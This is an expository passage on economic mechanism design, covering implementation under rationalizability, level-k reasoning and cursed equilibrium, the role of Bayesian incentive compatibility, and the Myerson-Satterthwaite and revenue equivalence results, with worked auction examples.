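Under Maskin's rules, all three people could name b in the first state and get it through rule 3, and none would want to change. Bergemann and colleagues alter rules 2 and 3 so that a person gets her choice only with probability $(k-1)/k$, where $k$ is a number she names. Otherwise she gets a lottery worse for her than the best she could choose. A larger $k$ is always better for her, so no best reply leads to these rules, and the planner can impose a on three people who all want b. The theorem is impressive, but it relies on the absence of best replies, the device Jackson criticized in integer games.

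When $f$ is not responsive, recombination causes a problem. Suppose $f$ prescribes the same outcome in $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$, and that in $\theta_2$ there is one equilibrium in which everyone names $\theta_2$ and another in which everyone names $\theta_3$. Both equilibria give the prescribed outcome, so there is no problem under Nash equilibrium. Under rationalizability, however, some people may name $\theta_2$ while others name $\theta_3$, which the mechanism treats as a disagreement.

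The remedy is to put such states into groups and count any mixture of reports from one group as agreement. The whistle-blower must then be able to object to every state in the group. Let $P(\theta)$ be the group that contains $\theta$, with $f$ constant on each group. Xiong requires that whenever $\theta'$ is not in $P(\theta)$, there is one person $i$ who has, for every $\hat\theta\in P(\theta)$, an outcome $y_{\hat\theta}$ with

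$$u_i(f(\theta),\hat\theta)>u_i(y_{\hat\theta},\hat\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(y_{\hat\theta},\theta')>u_i(f(\theta),\theta').$$

Bergemann and colleagues used a stronger condition, with a single $y$ for the whole group. Xiong lets the outcome depend on which state another person names. If there are three or more people and $f$ never gives anyone her worst outcome, then $f$ is implementable in rationalizable strategies exactly when some grouping of the states meets Xiong's condition.

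Xiong's full characterization also covers functions that give people their worst outcomes. Suppose $f(\theta)$ is the worst outcome for $i$ in state $\theta$. She has a rationalizable message that is a best reply to some belief and gives her $f(\theta)$. Against that belief, none of her other messages can do worse, because $f(\theta)$ is her worst outcome, or better, because the first message is a best reply. So all her messages are rationalizable, and the planner has to ignore her in that state.

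But the planner doesn't know the state, so she has to infer from the reports whom to ignore. In an example with four people and three states, person 4 gets her worst outcome in the first state, person 3 in the second and person 2 in the third. The mechanism treats the first state as agreed if persons 1, 2 and 3 report it, the second if 1, 2 and 4 do, and the third if 1, 3 and 4 do.

So for functions under complete information, rationalizability is more demanding than Nash equilibrium. Kunimoto and colleagues note that Xiong's mechanism always has a Nash equilibrium, so it implements the function under both concepts. However, Bergemann and colleagues give an example of a function that can be implemented in Nash equilibrium but not in rationalizable strategies.

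### Deceptions

With private information, an agent misreports by acting as if she were a different type. A deception $\beta$ specifies which type each type imitates. If $\sigma$ is an equilibrium that yields $f$, agents who follow $\beta$ play $\sigma\circ\beta$ and produce $f\circ\beta$. When $f\circ\beta$ differs from $f$, the planner needs an agent to object.

Jackson used a condition called Bayesian monotonicity. For a single function, it requires that for every deception with $f\circ\beta\ne f$ there be an agent $i$, a type $t_i$ and a rule $y$, which assigns an outcome to each report of the others' types, such that

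$$U_i(y\circ\beta_{-i}\mid t_i)>U_i(f\circ\beta\mid t_i)$$

and

$$U_i(f\mid \tilde t_i)\ge U_i(y\mid\tilde t_i)\quad\text{for every type }\tilde t_i\text{ of agent } i.$$

Here $U_i(\cdot\mid t_i)$ is the expected utility of type $t_i$. In the auction, under $y$, Tom buys the object for 70 if Ines reports 100, and nobody buys it if she reports 40. When Ines always reports 100, $y$ gives Tom 30 if his value is 100, while the deception gives him 0. When she is truthful, neither of Tom's types gains from $y$.

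The proof that the condition is necessary follows the one for complete information. Since $\sigma\circ\beta$ must not be an equilibrium, some type $t_i$ gains by sending another message $m_i'$. Let $y(t_{-i})=g(m_i',\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}))$. Because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium, no type of agent $i$ can gain by sending $m_i'$ against $\sigma_{-i}$.

That last step uses rational expectations. All types of agent $i$ expect the same $\sigma_{-i}$, so an objection available to one type is available to every type and mustn't tempt any of them. Kunimoto and Saran explain that the planner can use more objections if expectations can differ between types. Suppose one type of Ines expects Tom to send $m$, and another expects him to send $m'$. The planner can then attach an objection to $m'$ even if it would tempt the first type, because she doesn't expect Tom to send $m'$.

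### Weak interim rationalizable monotonicity

A type can have many rationalizable messages, so it may imitate several types. Under rationalizability, a deception therefore assigns to each type $t_i$ a set $\beta_i(t_i)$ of types, including $t_i$ itself. The deception is unacceptable if $f(t')\ne f(t)$ for some $t$ and some $t'\in\beta(t)$.

Kunimoto and colleagues define weak interim rationalizable monotonicity (weak IRM) as follows. For every unacceptable deception, there must be an agent $i$, a type $t_i$, and a type $t_i'\in\beta_i(t_i)$ that $f$ does not treat exactly like $t_i$. Let $\psi_i$ be any belief over the others' true types $t_{-i}$ and a type profile $\tilde t$ such that

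1. $\psi_i(t_{-i},\tilde t)>0$ only if $\tilde t_{-i}\in\beta_{-i}(t_{-i})$,
2. $\sum_{\tilde t}\psi_i(t_{-i},\tilde t)=p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)$ for every $t_{-i}$.

For each such belief there must be a social choice function $f'$ such that

3. for every type $\tilde t_i$, either $f'(\tilde t_i,\cdot)=f(\tilde t_i,\cdot)$ or $U_i(f\mid\tilde t_i)>U_i(f'(\tilde t_i,\cdot)\mid\tilde t_i)$,
4. $\displaystyle\sum_{t_{-i},\tilde t}\psi_i(t_{-i},\tilde t)\,u_i\big(f'(\tilde t),t\big)>\sum_{t_{-i},\tilde t}\psi_i(t_{-i},\tilde t)\,u_i\big(f(t_i',\tilde t_{-i}),t\big).$

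The others imitate the types $\tilde t_{-i}$, which the deception allows by condition 1. By condition 2, the agent is still right about how likely the others' true types are. By condition 4, she prefers the objection $f'$ to going along with the deception. She must have such an objection under *every* belief $\psi_i$, because the planner doesn't know what she expects, but the objection can differ from one belief to another.

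The unusual part is $\tilde t_i$, one of agent $i$'s own types. The others' messages may justify the behaviour of one of her types and not another, and $\tilde t_i$ is the type whose behaviour they justify. Under condition 3, only type $\tilde t_i$ has to find the objection attached to those messages unattractive, whereas Bayesian monotonicity requires a single $y$ that no type would gain from.

Bergemann and Morris introduced an earlier condition, interim rationalizable monotonicity (IRM), in 2008. It adds to weak IRM the requirement that $f'$ not depend on $\tilde t_i$, so a single objection must again be unattractive to every type. IRM implies Bayesian monotonicity, but weak IRM does not.

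Kunimoto and colleagues proved that weak IRM is necessary for implementation in rationalizable strategies, except that $f$ may need changing at type profiles nobody considers possible. Weak IRM is also sufficient under the mild condition that, among outcomes no better for her than $f$, every type always has something to choose between.

### A function that only rationalizability can implement

The difference matters in an example of theirs with two players. Call player 1's types 1A, 1B and 1C, and player 2's types 2A and 2B. The function picks whichever of six outcomes gives the largest total utility:

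| | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|
| **1A** | a | b |
| **1B** | c | d |
| **1C** | c | d |

Type 1A thinks she faces 2A with probability 0.99, while 1B and 1C are certain that they face 2B. Type 2A considers all three types of player 1 equally likely, and 2B is certain of facing 1B. The other two outcomes are z and z′. These are the utilities of player 1 that matter:

| | a | b | c | d | z | z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
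| 1A facing 2A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1A facing 2B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1B facing 2B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1C facing 2B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose 1A imitates 1B and 2A imitates 2B, while everyone else is truthful. The outcome is then always d. Type 2A won't object, because d is among her favourites whichever type she faces. Types 1B, 1C and 2B are truthful and certain that they face somebody truthful, so any objection that benefited them now would also benefit them if everyone were truthful.

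That leaves 1A, who expects 2.99 from d and would rather have a, z or z′. In an equilibrium, though, 1B and 1C could also claim whatever the planner offers her against a report of 2B, so the offer must be worth no more to them than the 3 they get from d. Both prefer a to d, 1B prefers z to d, and 1C prefers z′ to d. An even mixture of z and z′ is worth 3.5 to each of them. Giving z, z′ and b probability ⅓ each lowers this to 3, but that lottery is worth only about 2.67 to 1A. Kunimoto and colleagues show that every other lottery also fails. The function therefore violates Bayesian monotonicity, and no mechanism implements it in Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

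Under rationalizability, the offer against a report of 2B can depend on which type of player 1 the message is meant for:

| Message meant for | Offer | Value to that type if all are truthful | Value to 1A facing 2A | Value to 1A facing 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | ⅔ z, ⅓ z′ | 3.987 (from $f$: 3.99) | 4 | 2.67 |
| 1B | z′ | 2 (from $f$: 3) | 4 | 4 |
| 1C | ⅘ z, ⅕ c | 2.2 (from $f$: 3) | 3.2 | 2.2 |

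(The first row also assumes that the offer is a when player 2 reports 2A.) Each offer is worse than $f$ for the type it must not tempt. But each is better for 1A than d, which gives her 3 against 2A and 2 against 2B, so she objects whatever she believes about the message. Kunimoto and colleagues check the remaining deceptions and find that the function satisfies weak IRM.

Their mechanism asks each player to name her own type, the other player's type and a positive whole number. If both numbers are 1, the planner applies $f$ to the types that the players name for themselves. If only one player names a number above 1, she may object by choosing an offer from a menu. The menu depends on the type that the other player named for her, and contains only offers that this type would not prefer to $f$. The higher her number, the more likely she is to get the offer she chose.

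Truth-telling is rationalizable here. Type 1B can expect 2B to name 1B, and type 1C can expect 2B to name 1C. Player 2 doesn't care which type he names for player 1 as long as nobody objects, so both expectations are allowed.

They can't both be right, so the mechanism has no equilibrium. In every rationalizable solution, everyone names the number 1 and the outcome is $f$, so the same would have to hold in an equilibrium. Type 2B would name some type for player 1, perhaps at random, and whatever he did, 1B or 1C would gain by objecting. If he might name 1C, 1B gains by objecting and choosing z from that menu. If he might name 1B, 1C gains by choosing z′. If he might name 1A, both gain, for instance by choosing a with probability 0.99 and b otherwise, which is worth 3.98 to each of them.

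The example also disproved a 2012 claim by Oury and Tercieux that IRM is necessary for implementation in rationalizable strategies. The function violates Bayesian monotonicity, and therefore IRM, but a mechanism still implements it. The published version by Kunimoto and colleagues adds further examples. Bergemann and Morris had shown that IRM is necessary for finite mechanisms, so the planner can implement such a function only with infinitely many messages.

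The example also depends on $f$ treating 1B and 1C alike. For robust implementation, Kunimoto and Saran find that the corresponding gap closes when $f$ responds to every difference in an agent's tastes. If $f$ gave 1B and 1C different outcomes, each would have to prefer her own, and the planner would have more objections available that tempt neither. But functions that ignore some differences are common. For example, if a bridge is built whenever people's combined valuations exceed its cost, two nearby valuations will often lead to the same decision.

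These are the necessary conditions for a single function:

| Solution concept | Information | Necessary condition | When the others are truthful, objecting must not pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | complete | Maskin monotonicity | the whistle-blower, who may be indifferent |
| Rationalizability | complete | strict Maskin monotonicity | the whistle-blower, who must lose |
| Bayesian Nash equilibrium | private | incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity | any type of the whistle-blower |
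| Interim correlated rationalizability | private | weak IRM | the type that the others' messages are meant for |
| Interim correlated rationalizability, finite mechanisms | private | IRM | any type of the whistle-blower |

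## How uniqueness makes incentive compatibility necessary, and where this fails

Monotonicity conditions determine whether a planner can eliminate unwanted solutions, while incentive compatibility restricts the function she wants to implement. Under Bayesian Nash equilibrium, $f$ must be BIC because a type who would gain by posing as another would know it. Someone with wrong expectations may not know it. For example, the level-1 buyer in the double auction would gain by bidding as though her value were higher, but she doesn't realize this.

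When the goal is a single function, a planner who faces such people usually can't implement it unless it is BIC. De Clippel and colleagues proved that BIC is still necessary under level-k reasoning, and Kunimoto and colleagues proved the same for rationalizability. Rubbini traced all these results to a property that both concepts share with equilibrium.

### Weak solution consistency

For a strategy profile $\sigma$, let

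$$V_i(t_i'\mid t_i,\sigma)=\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(g(\sigma_i(t_i'),\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i})),t\big).$$

This is the average utility of type $t_i$ if she sends the message that $\sigma$ assigns to type $t_i'$ and the others follow $\sigma$. It depends on what the others do in $\sigma$, even if she expects them to do something else.

A solution concept satisfies weak solution consistency (WSC) in a mechanism $\gamma$ if, for every agent $i$ and every type $t_i$, there is a solution $\sigma\in\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$ with

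$$V_i(t_i\mid t_i,\sigma)\ge V_i(t_i'\mid t_i,\sigma)\quad\text{for every type } t_i'.$$

So each type needs one solution in which she wouldn't gain by acting as another of her types, and this solution can differ across types. The condition also doesn't cover messages that none of agent $i$'s types send in $\sigma$, so it is weaker than requiring a best reply.

In the two-by-three mechanism, rationalizability satisfies WSC. In one solution, Row sends U if her type is 1 and D if it is −1, while Column always sends L. Row's type 1 gets outcome a, worth 1 to her, and would get b, worth 0, by acting as type −1. Type −1 does best with D in every solution, and Column is always indifferent. In another solution, Row uses the same strategy but Column always sends M. Type 1 then gets b, but would get c, worth 1, by acting as type −1. WSC permits this second solution because type 1 does not gain by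 acting as type −1 in the first.

### The theorem and its proof

By Rubbini's Theorem 1, if $\gamma$ fully implements $f$ and the solution concept satisfies WSC in $\gamma$, then $f$ is BIC.

1. Take any agent $i$ and any type $t_i$. By WSC, there is a solution $\sigma$ with $V_i(t_i\mid t_i,\sigma)\ge V_i(t_i'\mid t_i,\sigma)$ for every $t_i'$.
2. By uniqueness, $g(\sigma_i(t_i),\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}))=f(t_i,t_{-i})$ for every $t_{-i}$.
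3. Uniqueness holds at every type profile, including those where agent $i$ really is of type $t_i'$, so $g(\sigma_i(t_i'),\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}))=f(t_i',t_{-i})$.
4. Substituting both equations into the inequality gives
$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(f(t_i,t_{-i}),t\big)\ge\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(f(t_i',t_{-i}),t\big),$$
which is the BIC inequality for type $t_i$.
5. For another type or another agent, WSC may supply a different solution. That solution also induces $f$, so the same function satisfies everyone's inequalities.

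Without uniqueness, step 5 would fail because the solutions for different types could induce different functions, each satisfying only some of the inequalities. This is why the two-by-three mechanism, whose solutions don't all give the same function, can have a solution that gives b when Row's type is 1 and c when it is −1, although that function isn't BIC.

Under Bayesian Nash equilibrium, incentive compatibility is necessary even without uniqueness. Every type best replies to the same profile $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ satisfies the inequality in step 1 for all agents and types at once. Any function that results from at least one equilibrium is therefore BIC.

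Rubbini also proved a converse: if $\gamma$ fully implements $f$ and $f$ is BIC, then the solution concept satisfies WSC in $\gamma$. A solution $\sigma$ exists by nonemptiness and induces $f$ by uniqueness, so replacing $f$ with $g\circ\sigma$ in the BIC inequalities gives WSC. WSC and BIC are therefore the same inequalities for a mechanism that implements $f$.

The theorem is therefore less deep than it sounds when described as a characterization of "all solution concepts that require BIC". It is useful because the main work is checking WSC for a solution concept, and one can often do that without knowing which function the planner wants.

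Rubbini offers a simpler test, called solution consistency. It requires that agents best reply to their expectations and that, for every type $t_i$, there be allowed expectations $e$ and a response $\sigma\in R(e)$ such that

$$(\sigma_i,e_{i,t_i})\in\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma).$$

If we combine an agent's own strategy with the strategies she expects from the others, the resulting profile is also a solution. In a mechanism that implements $f$, this profile yields $f$, so she predicts the outcome correctly at every type profile even if she is wrong about the others' strategies. The plain-language summary in *Research Statement* (Rubbini 2023) describes incentive compatibility as necessary whenever agents can accurately predict the outcome.

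Also, if a solution concept satisfies WSC, so does any larger one, because each type's suitable solution in $\mathrm{Sol}(\gamma)$ remains when the planner adds more. A planner therefore can't avoid BIC by becoming more cautious and allowing for more solutions. Any concept that counts all Bayesian Nash equilibria as possible satisfies WSC in every mechanism that has such an equilibrium.

Agents also need not have common knowledge of one another's rationality. Rubbini shows that WSC comes close to assuming three things about each type: she chooses well among the messages of her own types, she knows how likely the others' types are, and she knows that she could imitate another type.

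### Level-k reasoning, and why level 2 must be possible

To check WSC for level-k reasoning with $K\ge2$, let $\sigma^1_{-i}$ be level-1 strategies for everyone except agent $i$, and let $\sigma^2_i$ be her best reply to them. The profile $(\sigma^2_i,\sigma^1_{-i})$ is a solution because the planner allows every combination of levels. In this solution, agent $i$ is right about how the others play, so none of her types would gain by acting as another.

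De Clippel and colleagues had proved the level-k result earlier by the same route. If the mechanism implements $f$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i(f(t),t)
&=\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(g(\sigma_i^2(t_i),\sigma_{-i}^1(t_{-i})),t\big)\\
&\ge\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(g(\sigma_i^2(t_i'),\sigma_{-i}^1(t_{-i})),t\big)\\
&=\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i(f(t_i',t_{-i}),t).
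\end{aligned}$$

The equalities come from uniqueness and the inequality from the best reply. The anchor appears in none of them, so BIC is necessary even under the generous assumption that the planner can choose the anchor.

The argument fails if everyone is at level 1. A level-1 agent expects the others to follow the anchor, but nobody does. Her strategy combined with the strategies she expects from the others isn't a solution, so uniqueness doesn't guarantee that she predicts the outcome correctly.

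Having agents at level 2 does not by itself guarantee BIC. If the planner knew that both traders in the double auction were at level 2, each would wrongly expect the other to be at level 1, and the resulting function would again violate BIC. A buyer with a value of 1 could raise her average gain from $\tfrac{31}{108}$ to $\tfrac{32}{108}$ by bidding as though her value were $\tfrac56$. De Clippel and colleagues note that their proof requires only that, for each agent, the planner consider it possible that that agent is exactly one level above everyone else. The proof would also not apply if the planner knew that all levels were odd, but it is hard to see how she could know that.

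### Why incentives must be strict

Suppose the planner wants Ines to buy the object for 100 if her value is 100 and to get nothing if her value is 40. This function is BIC, since Ines gains nothing whichever value she reports when her value is 100, but it isn't level-k implementable.

In any mechanism that implemented this rule, a level-2 Ines with value 100 would be indifferent between her own message and the one she would send if her value were 40. Both would be best replies, so in some solution she would send the value-40 message and not get the object. Lowering the price to 99 removes the problem.

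The general argument takes the level-2 strategy $\sigma_i^2$ from the proof above and supposes that type $t_i$ would do equally well under $f$ by reporting $t_i'$. Let $\tau_i$ be the same strategy except that type $t_i$ now sends the message $\sigma_i^2(t_i')$. This is still a best reply to $\sigma_{-i}^1$, so $(\tau_i,\sigma_{-i}^1)$ is a solution. By uniqueness, for every $t_{-i}$,

$$f(t_i,t_{-i})=g\big(\tau_i(t_i),\sigma_{-i}^1(t_{-i})\big)=g\big(\sigma_i^2(t_i'),\sigma_{-i}^1(t_{-i})\big)=f(t_i',t_{-i}).$$

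An agent can therefore be indifferent between two reports only if both give the same outcome whatever the other agents report. De Clippel and colleagues call this condition strict-if-responsive Bayesian incentive compatibility (SIRBIC). It requires $f$ to be BIC, with a strict inequality whenever $f(t_i,t_{-i})\ne f(t_i',t_{-i})$ for some $t_{-i}$.

The planner's original function for Ines and Tom satisfies SIRBIC, because lying costs either type of buyer 15 on average. An auction with a reserve price can also satisfy it. Bidders with values below the reserve are indifferent between many reports, but $f$ prescribes the same outcome whichever of those reports they make.

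Bayesian Nash equilibrium doesn't always require strictness. If one agent switches to an equally good message, the others' expectations become wrong and they may want to switch too, so the new profile need not be an equilibrium. In the trip by train or bus, for example, Bob would want to switch when it is sunny if Alice did. Under level-k reasoning and rationalizability, however, he may never learn that he should switch.

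For level-k reasoning, SIRBIC is sufficient as well as necessary if the planner can use a direct mechanism with truthful reporting as the anchor. A level-1 agent expects truthful reports, so under SIRBIC she reports her own type or one that $f$ treats identically. A level-2 agent expects such reports, which lead to the same outcomes as truthful ones, so her best reports are the same as a level-1 agent's. The same argument applies at every higher level.

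With this anchor, the planner doesn't need a monotonicity condition. The equilibrium in which Ines always reports 100 and Tom always reports 40 isn't a problem, because no chain of best replies from the truth leads there. In a later paper, de Clippel and colleagues note that SIRBIC is also exactly what a planner needs for partial implementation in a strict equilibrium. How much the absence of a monotonicity condition helps her depends on whether people's reasoning starts from the truth. De Clippel and colleagues cite experiments that support truthful anchors and suggest that a planner may be able to make the truth salient, but she can't be sure of it.

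Rubbini generalizes the strictness result in his Theorem 2, which claims that if $f$ is BIC and implementable, and all best replies to allowed expectations are solutions ($R=B$), then $f$ satisfies SIRBIC. This is too strong as stated. Suppose the planner offers Ines the object at a price of 70 if Tom chooses Left and 100 if he chooses Right. Tom receives 1 for choosing Right. Everyone is at level 1, and Tom's anchor is Left.

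Tom chooses Right. Ines expects a price of 70, so she buys if her value is 100 and declines if it is 40. There is one solution, in which Ines pays 100 when her value is 100. The resulting function is BIC, and every best reply is a solution, yet Ines would do equally well under $f$ by reporting 40 when her value is 100. She still buys in the mechanism because she expects to gain 30.

The proof assumes that an agent who is indifferent under $f$ is also indifferent given what the agent expects. The two kinds of indifference coincide if solution consistency holds, so adding that condition repairs the theorem. Solution consistency holds for level-k reasoning with $K\ge2$, and the gap does not affect the results of de Clippel and colleagues.

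### Checking rationalizability

For rationalizability, BIC follows almost directly from the definition. If a message $m_i$ is rationalizable for type $t_i$, it is a best reply to some belief $\lambda_i$ that gives positive probability only to rationalizable messages of the others. In a mechanism that implements $f$, every combination of rationalizable messages gives the outcome $f$ prescribes. Type $t_i$ therefore expects $f(t_i,t_{-i})$ from sending $m_i$ and $f(t_i',t_{-i})$ from sending any rationalizable message of type $t_i'$. Since $m_i$ is a best reply, she can't prefer the second, which is what BIC requires.

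Incentives must be strict here too. If type $t_i$ were indifferent between her own message and that of type $t_i'$, the message of type $t_i'$ would also be a best reply to $\lambda_i$, and thus rationalizable for her. It would then have to give both $f(t_i,t_{-i})$ and $f(t_i',t_{-i})$, so these outcomes would have to be equal.

Rubbini's slightly different check starts from a solution $\sigma$ and replaces agent $i$'s strategy with a best reply to $\sigma_{-i}$, which gives another rationalizable profile. This requires such a best reply to exist, and in some infinite mechanisms it doesn't. The argument from $\lambda_i$ avoids this difficulty because a rationalizable message is always a best reply to something.

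The same argument applies to the variant of rationalizability that limits agents' beliefs in advance, because each agent still expects only messages that survive the deletion. Rubbini was the first to study full implementation under this variant.

An agent's expectations can be badly wrong in all these cases. In the auction for Ines and Tom, Ines could expect Tom always to report 40 when he actually tells the truth. But that auction doesn't satisfy uniqueness under rationalizability. In a mechanism that does, none of the mistakes an agent can still make would change the outcome, so a mistaken expectation can't keep an agent from noticing a profitable lie.

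### Cursed equilibrium

Cursed equilibrium, introduced by Eyster and Rabin in 2005, describes people who know how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. For example, a bidder might correctly predict how often she will win an auction but overlook that winning is a sign the others had bad news about the object.

A parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1 measures the size of the mistake. If the others play $\sigma_{-i}$, agent $i$ replies as though they played

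$$\bar\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i})=(1-\chi)\,\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i})+\chi\sum_{s_{-i}}p_i(s_{-i}\mid t_i)\,\sigma_{-i}(s_{-i}).$$

Each agent thinks the others act according to their types with probability $1-\chi$ and like a random draw from the population with probability $\chi$. When $\chi=0$, this is Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Rubbini uses a two-player mechanism to show that WSC can fail. Each player's type is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other's. Each player chooses A or B. A player who chooses B gets 0. A player who chooses A gets her own type $t_i$ if the other chooses A, and $t_i+\zeta t_j$ if the other chooses B, where $t_j$ is the other's type.

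Take $\chi=0.5$ and $\zeta=3$. In the only cursed equilibrium, type 1 chooses A and type −1 chooses B. This is how A looks to type 1, and what it really gives her:

| Other's type | What the other does | True payoff from A | Expected chance that the other chooses A | Expected payoff from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| −1 | B | −2 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| **Average** | | **−0.5** | **0.5** | **0.25** |

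She expects 0.25 from A and 0 from B, so she chooses A. A actually gives her −0.5 on average, and she would get 0 by acting as type −1. She knows that the other player chooses B half the time, but she doesn't fully appreciate that only players of type −1 choose B, and that A turns out badly against them.

There are no other solutions, because whatever the others do, type 1 expects at least 0.25 from A and type −1 expects at most −0.25. The mechanism therefore satisfies nonemptiness and uniqueness, and it fully implements a function that isn't BIC. If the players had correct expectations, type 1 would choose A only two-thirds of the time in the symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

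A small mistake is enough for this. For any $\chi$ strictly between 0 and 1, the example works with any $\zeta$ between 2 and $2/(1-\chi)$. For instance, if $\chi=0.1$, then $\zeta=2.1$ works.

Cursed players' choices must still satisfy a form of incentive compatibility. In a companion paper on direct mechanisms, Rubbini shows that some mechanism has a cursed equilibrium that yields $f$ exactly when truth-telling is a best reply to cursed expectations about truthful opponents. The function in the example passes this test, since type 1 expects 0.25 from telling the truth and 0 from lying, while type −1 expects 0 and −1.75. The planner thus replaces one set of constraints with another that depends on $\chi$, which she would have to know.

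She would also be relying on a mistake that costs people money. Players of type 1 lose 0.5 on average each time they play, and they could learn from experience to avoid this, even without understanding why.

### Why private values restore the result

Values are private if an agent's utility depends only on the outcome and her own type. A cursed agent then makes no mistake that matters to her. Averaged over the others' types, the messages she expects are

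$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,\bar\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i})=(1-\chi)\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i})+\chi\sum_{s_{-i}}p_i(s_{-i}\mid t_i)\,\sigma_{-i}(s_{-i}).$$

The two sums on the right are the same, so the whole expression equals the true average. She is right about how often each message is sent and wrong only about who sends it. If her utility doesn't depend on who sends which message, she calculates the right expected utility for each of her own messages. Every cursed equilibrium is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and WSC holds.

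The auction for Ines and Tom has private values, so cursed bidders wouldn't help the planner there. They might help if she were selling drilling rights and each bidder had a separate estimate of how much oil was in the ground.

### Agents who project their own tastes onto others

Gagnon-Bartsch, Pagnozzi and Rosato (2021) proposed a model of people who think others' tastes are closer to their own than they really are. If another person's value is really a random amount $\tau$, an agent with value $t_i$ believes it to be $\chi t_i+(1-\chi)\tau$. With $\chi=\tfrac12$, a buyer with value 100 thinks the other buyer's value is 100 or 70, when it is really 100 or 40. In a naïve Bayesian equilibrium, each type acts as she would in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the game she wrongly thinks she is in.

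This mistake can matter even with private values. Suppose the planner offers Tom the object for 70, so he buys if and only if his value is 100. The planner also offers Ines a bet in which she receives 10 if Tom buys and pays 20 if he doesn't. Under full projection ($\chi=1$), Ines is sure that Tom's value equals her own, so she takes the bet if her value is 100 and declines if it is 40.

Each type has one best choice, so the mechanism fully implements a function. But when Ines's value is 100, she loses 5 on average from the bet, and she would lose nothing by acting as though her value were 40. So the function isn't BIC, and naïve Bayesian equilibrium violates WSC.

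Ines has mistaken beliefs about Tom's type, whereas level-k agents are wrong only about strategies. She correctly predicts what Tom does with each value. The function would satisfy BIC if we computed BIC from her beliefs about his value. It fails because BIC uses the true probabilities, which the planner knows and Ines doesn't.

Rubbini makes a much stronger claim for this concept. His Theorem 6 states that the planner can use Maskin's mechanism to implement every social choice function, whether or not the function is BIC, if there are at least three agents, they project fully, and two conditions on preferences hold. The first is an "economic environment", in which no outcome is the best possible one for any agent. The second is "single crossing", which means that preferences differ enough between type profiles for somebody to object to a false report. The idea is that an agent who projects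 fully believes she knows everyone's type, so she thinks she is playing a game of complete information.

The proof doesn't establish this. Each agent believes that everybody shares their value, so an agent with value 100 names the state in which all values are 100, while an agent with value 40 names the one in which all are 40. Maskin's mechanism treats these conflicting reports as a disagreement, which need not lead to $f$.

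No other mechanism could implement every function either. Suppose the planner wants to pay Ines 1 if her value is 40 and nothing if it is 100, whatever the others' values are. With value 100, Ines expects the others to act as people with value 100 do. If she sent the message she would send with value 40, she would correctly expect to receive 1. So full projection lets the planner implement some functions that aren't BIC, as the bet shows, but not all. The problem is in the April 2024 draft, the latest public version of a paper Rubbini first circulated in May 2023.

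### Efficient trade

In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that a buyer and a seller with private information can't always trade efficiently if participation is voluntary and nobody else puts in money. Their proof shows that no BIC function has all the required properties. By Theorem 1, then, no function with those properties can be fully implemented under any solution concept that satisfies WSC.

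The case where the value $v$ and the cost $c$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 shows how BIC leads to this. Let $U(v)$ be the average gain of a buyer with value $v$, and $Q(v)$ the probability that she trades. If she posed as a buyer with value $v'$, she would make the same payments and get the object with the same probability as that buyer, but the object would be worth $v-v'$ more to her. BIC therefore requires

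$$U(v)\ge U(v')+(v-v')\,Q(v').$$

The buyer with value $v'$ must not want to pose as $v$ either. Together, for $v>v'$, the two conditions give

$$(v-v')\,Q(v')\le U(v)-U(v')\le(v-v')\,Q(v),$$

so $U$ rises at the rate $Q(v)$.

Efficient trade means they trade whenever $v>c$, so $Q(v)=v$ and $U(v)=U(0)+\tfrac12v^2$. Participation is voluntary, so $U(0)$ is at least 0, and the buyer must gain at least $\tfrac16$ on average. By the same reasoning, the seller must also gain at least $\tfrac16$. Together they must gain at least $\tfrac13$, but efficient trade creates an average surplus of only $\tfrac16$, so somebody else would have to contribute at least $\tfrac16$ on average.

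The general theorem requires independent values with positive densities on overlapping intervals. Since the traders' values are private, the impossibility extends to cursed traders, to level-k traders with $K\ge2$, and to rationalizability. It doesn't extend to traders who are all known to be at level 1, or to a planner who accepts several prices for the same pair of values, as Kneeland's planner does.

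### Revenue equivalence

The relation between $U$ and $Q$ also determines what an auctioneer can earn. If $x(t_i)$ is the average payment of a bidder with value $t_i$ and the lowest possible value is $a_i$, then

$$x(t_i)=t_i\,Q(t_i)-U(a_i)-\int_{a_i}^{t_i}Q(s)\,ds.$$

By Myerson's revenue equivalence theorem, the winner at each type profile and the expected payoff of bidders with the lowest value determine average payments. Rubbini extends this result to any two functions that a planner can fully implement under a WSC concept, provided that they assign the object in the same way and that average payments and winning probabilities vary smoothly with values.

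Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. The higher value wins, and a bidder with value 0 pays nothing. Then a bidder with value $t_i$ wins with probability $Q(t_i)=t_i$ and has an expected payment of $x(t_i)=\tfrac12t_i^2$. Each bidder pays $\tfrac16$ on average, so the auctioneer earns $\tfrac13$ on average. If she requires this assignment and the same outcome in every solution, she can't earn more from level-k bidders than from perfectly informed ones.

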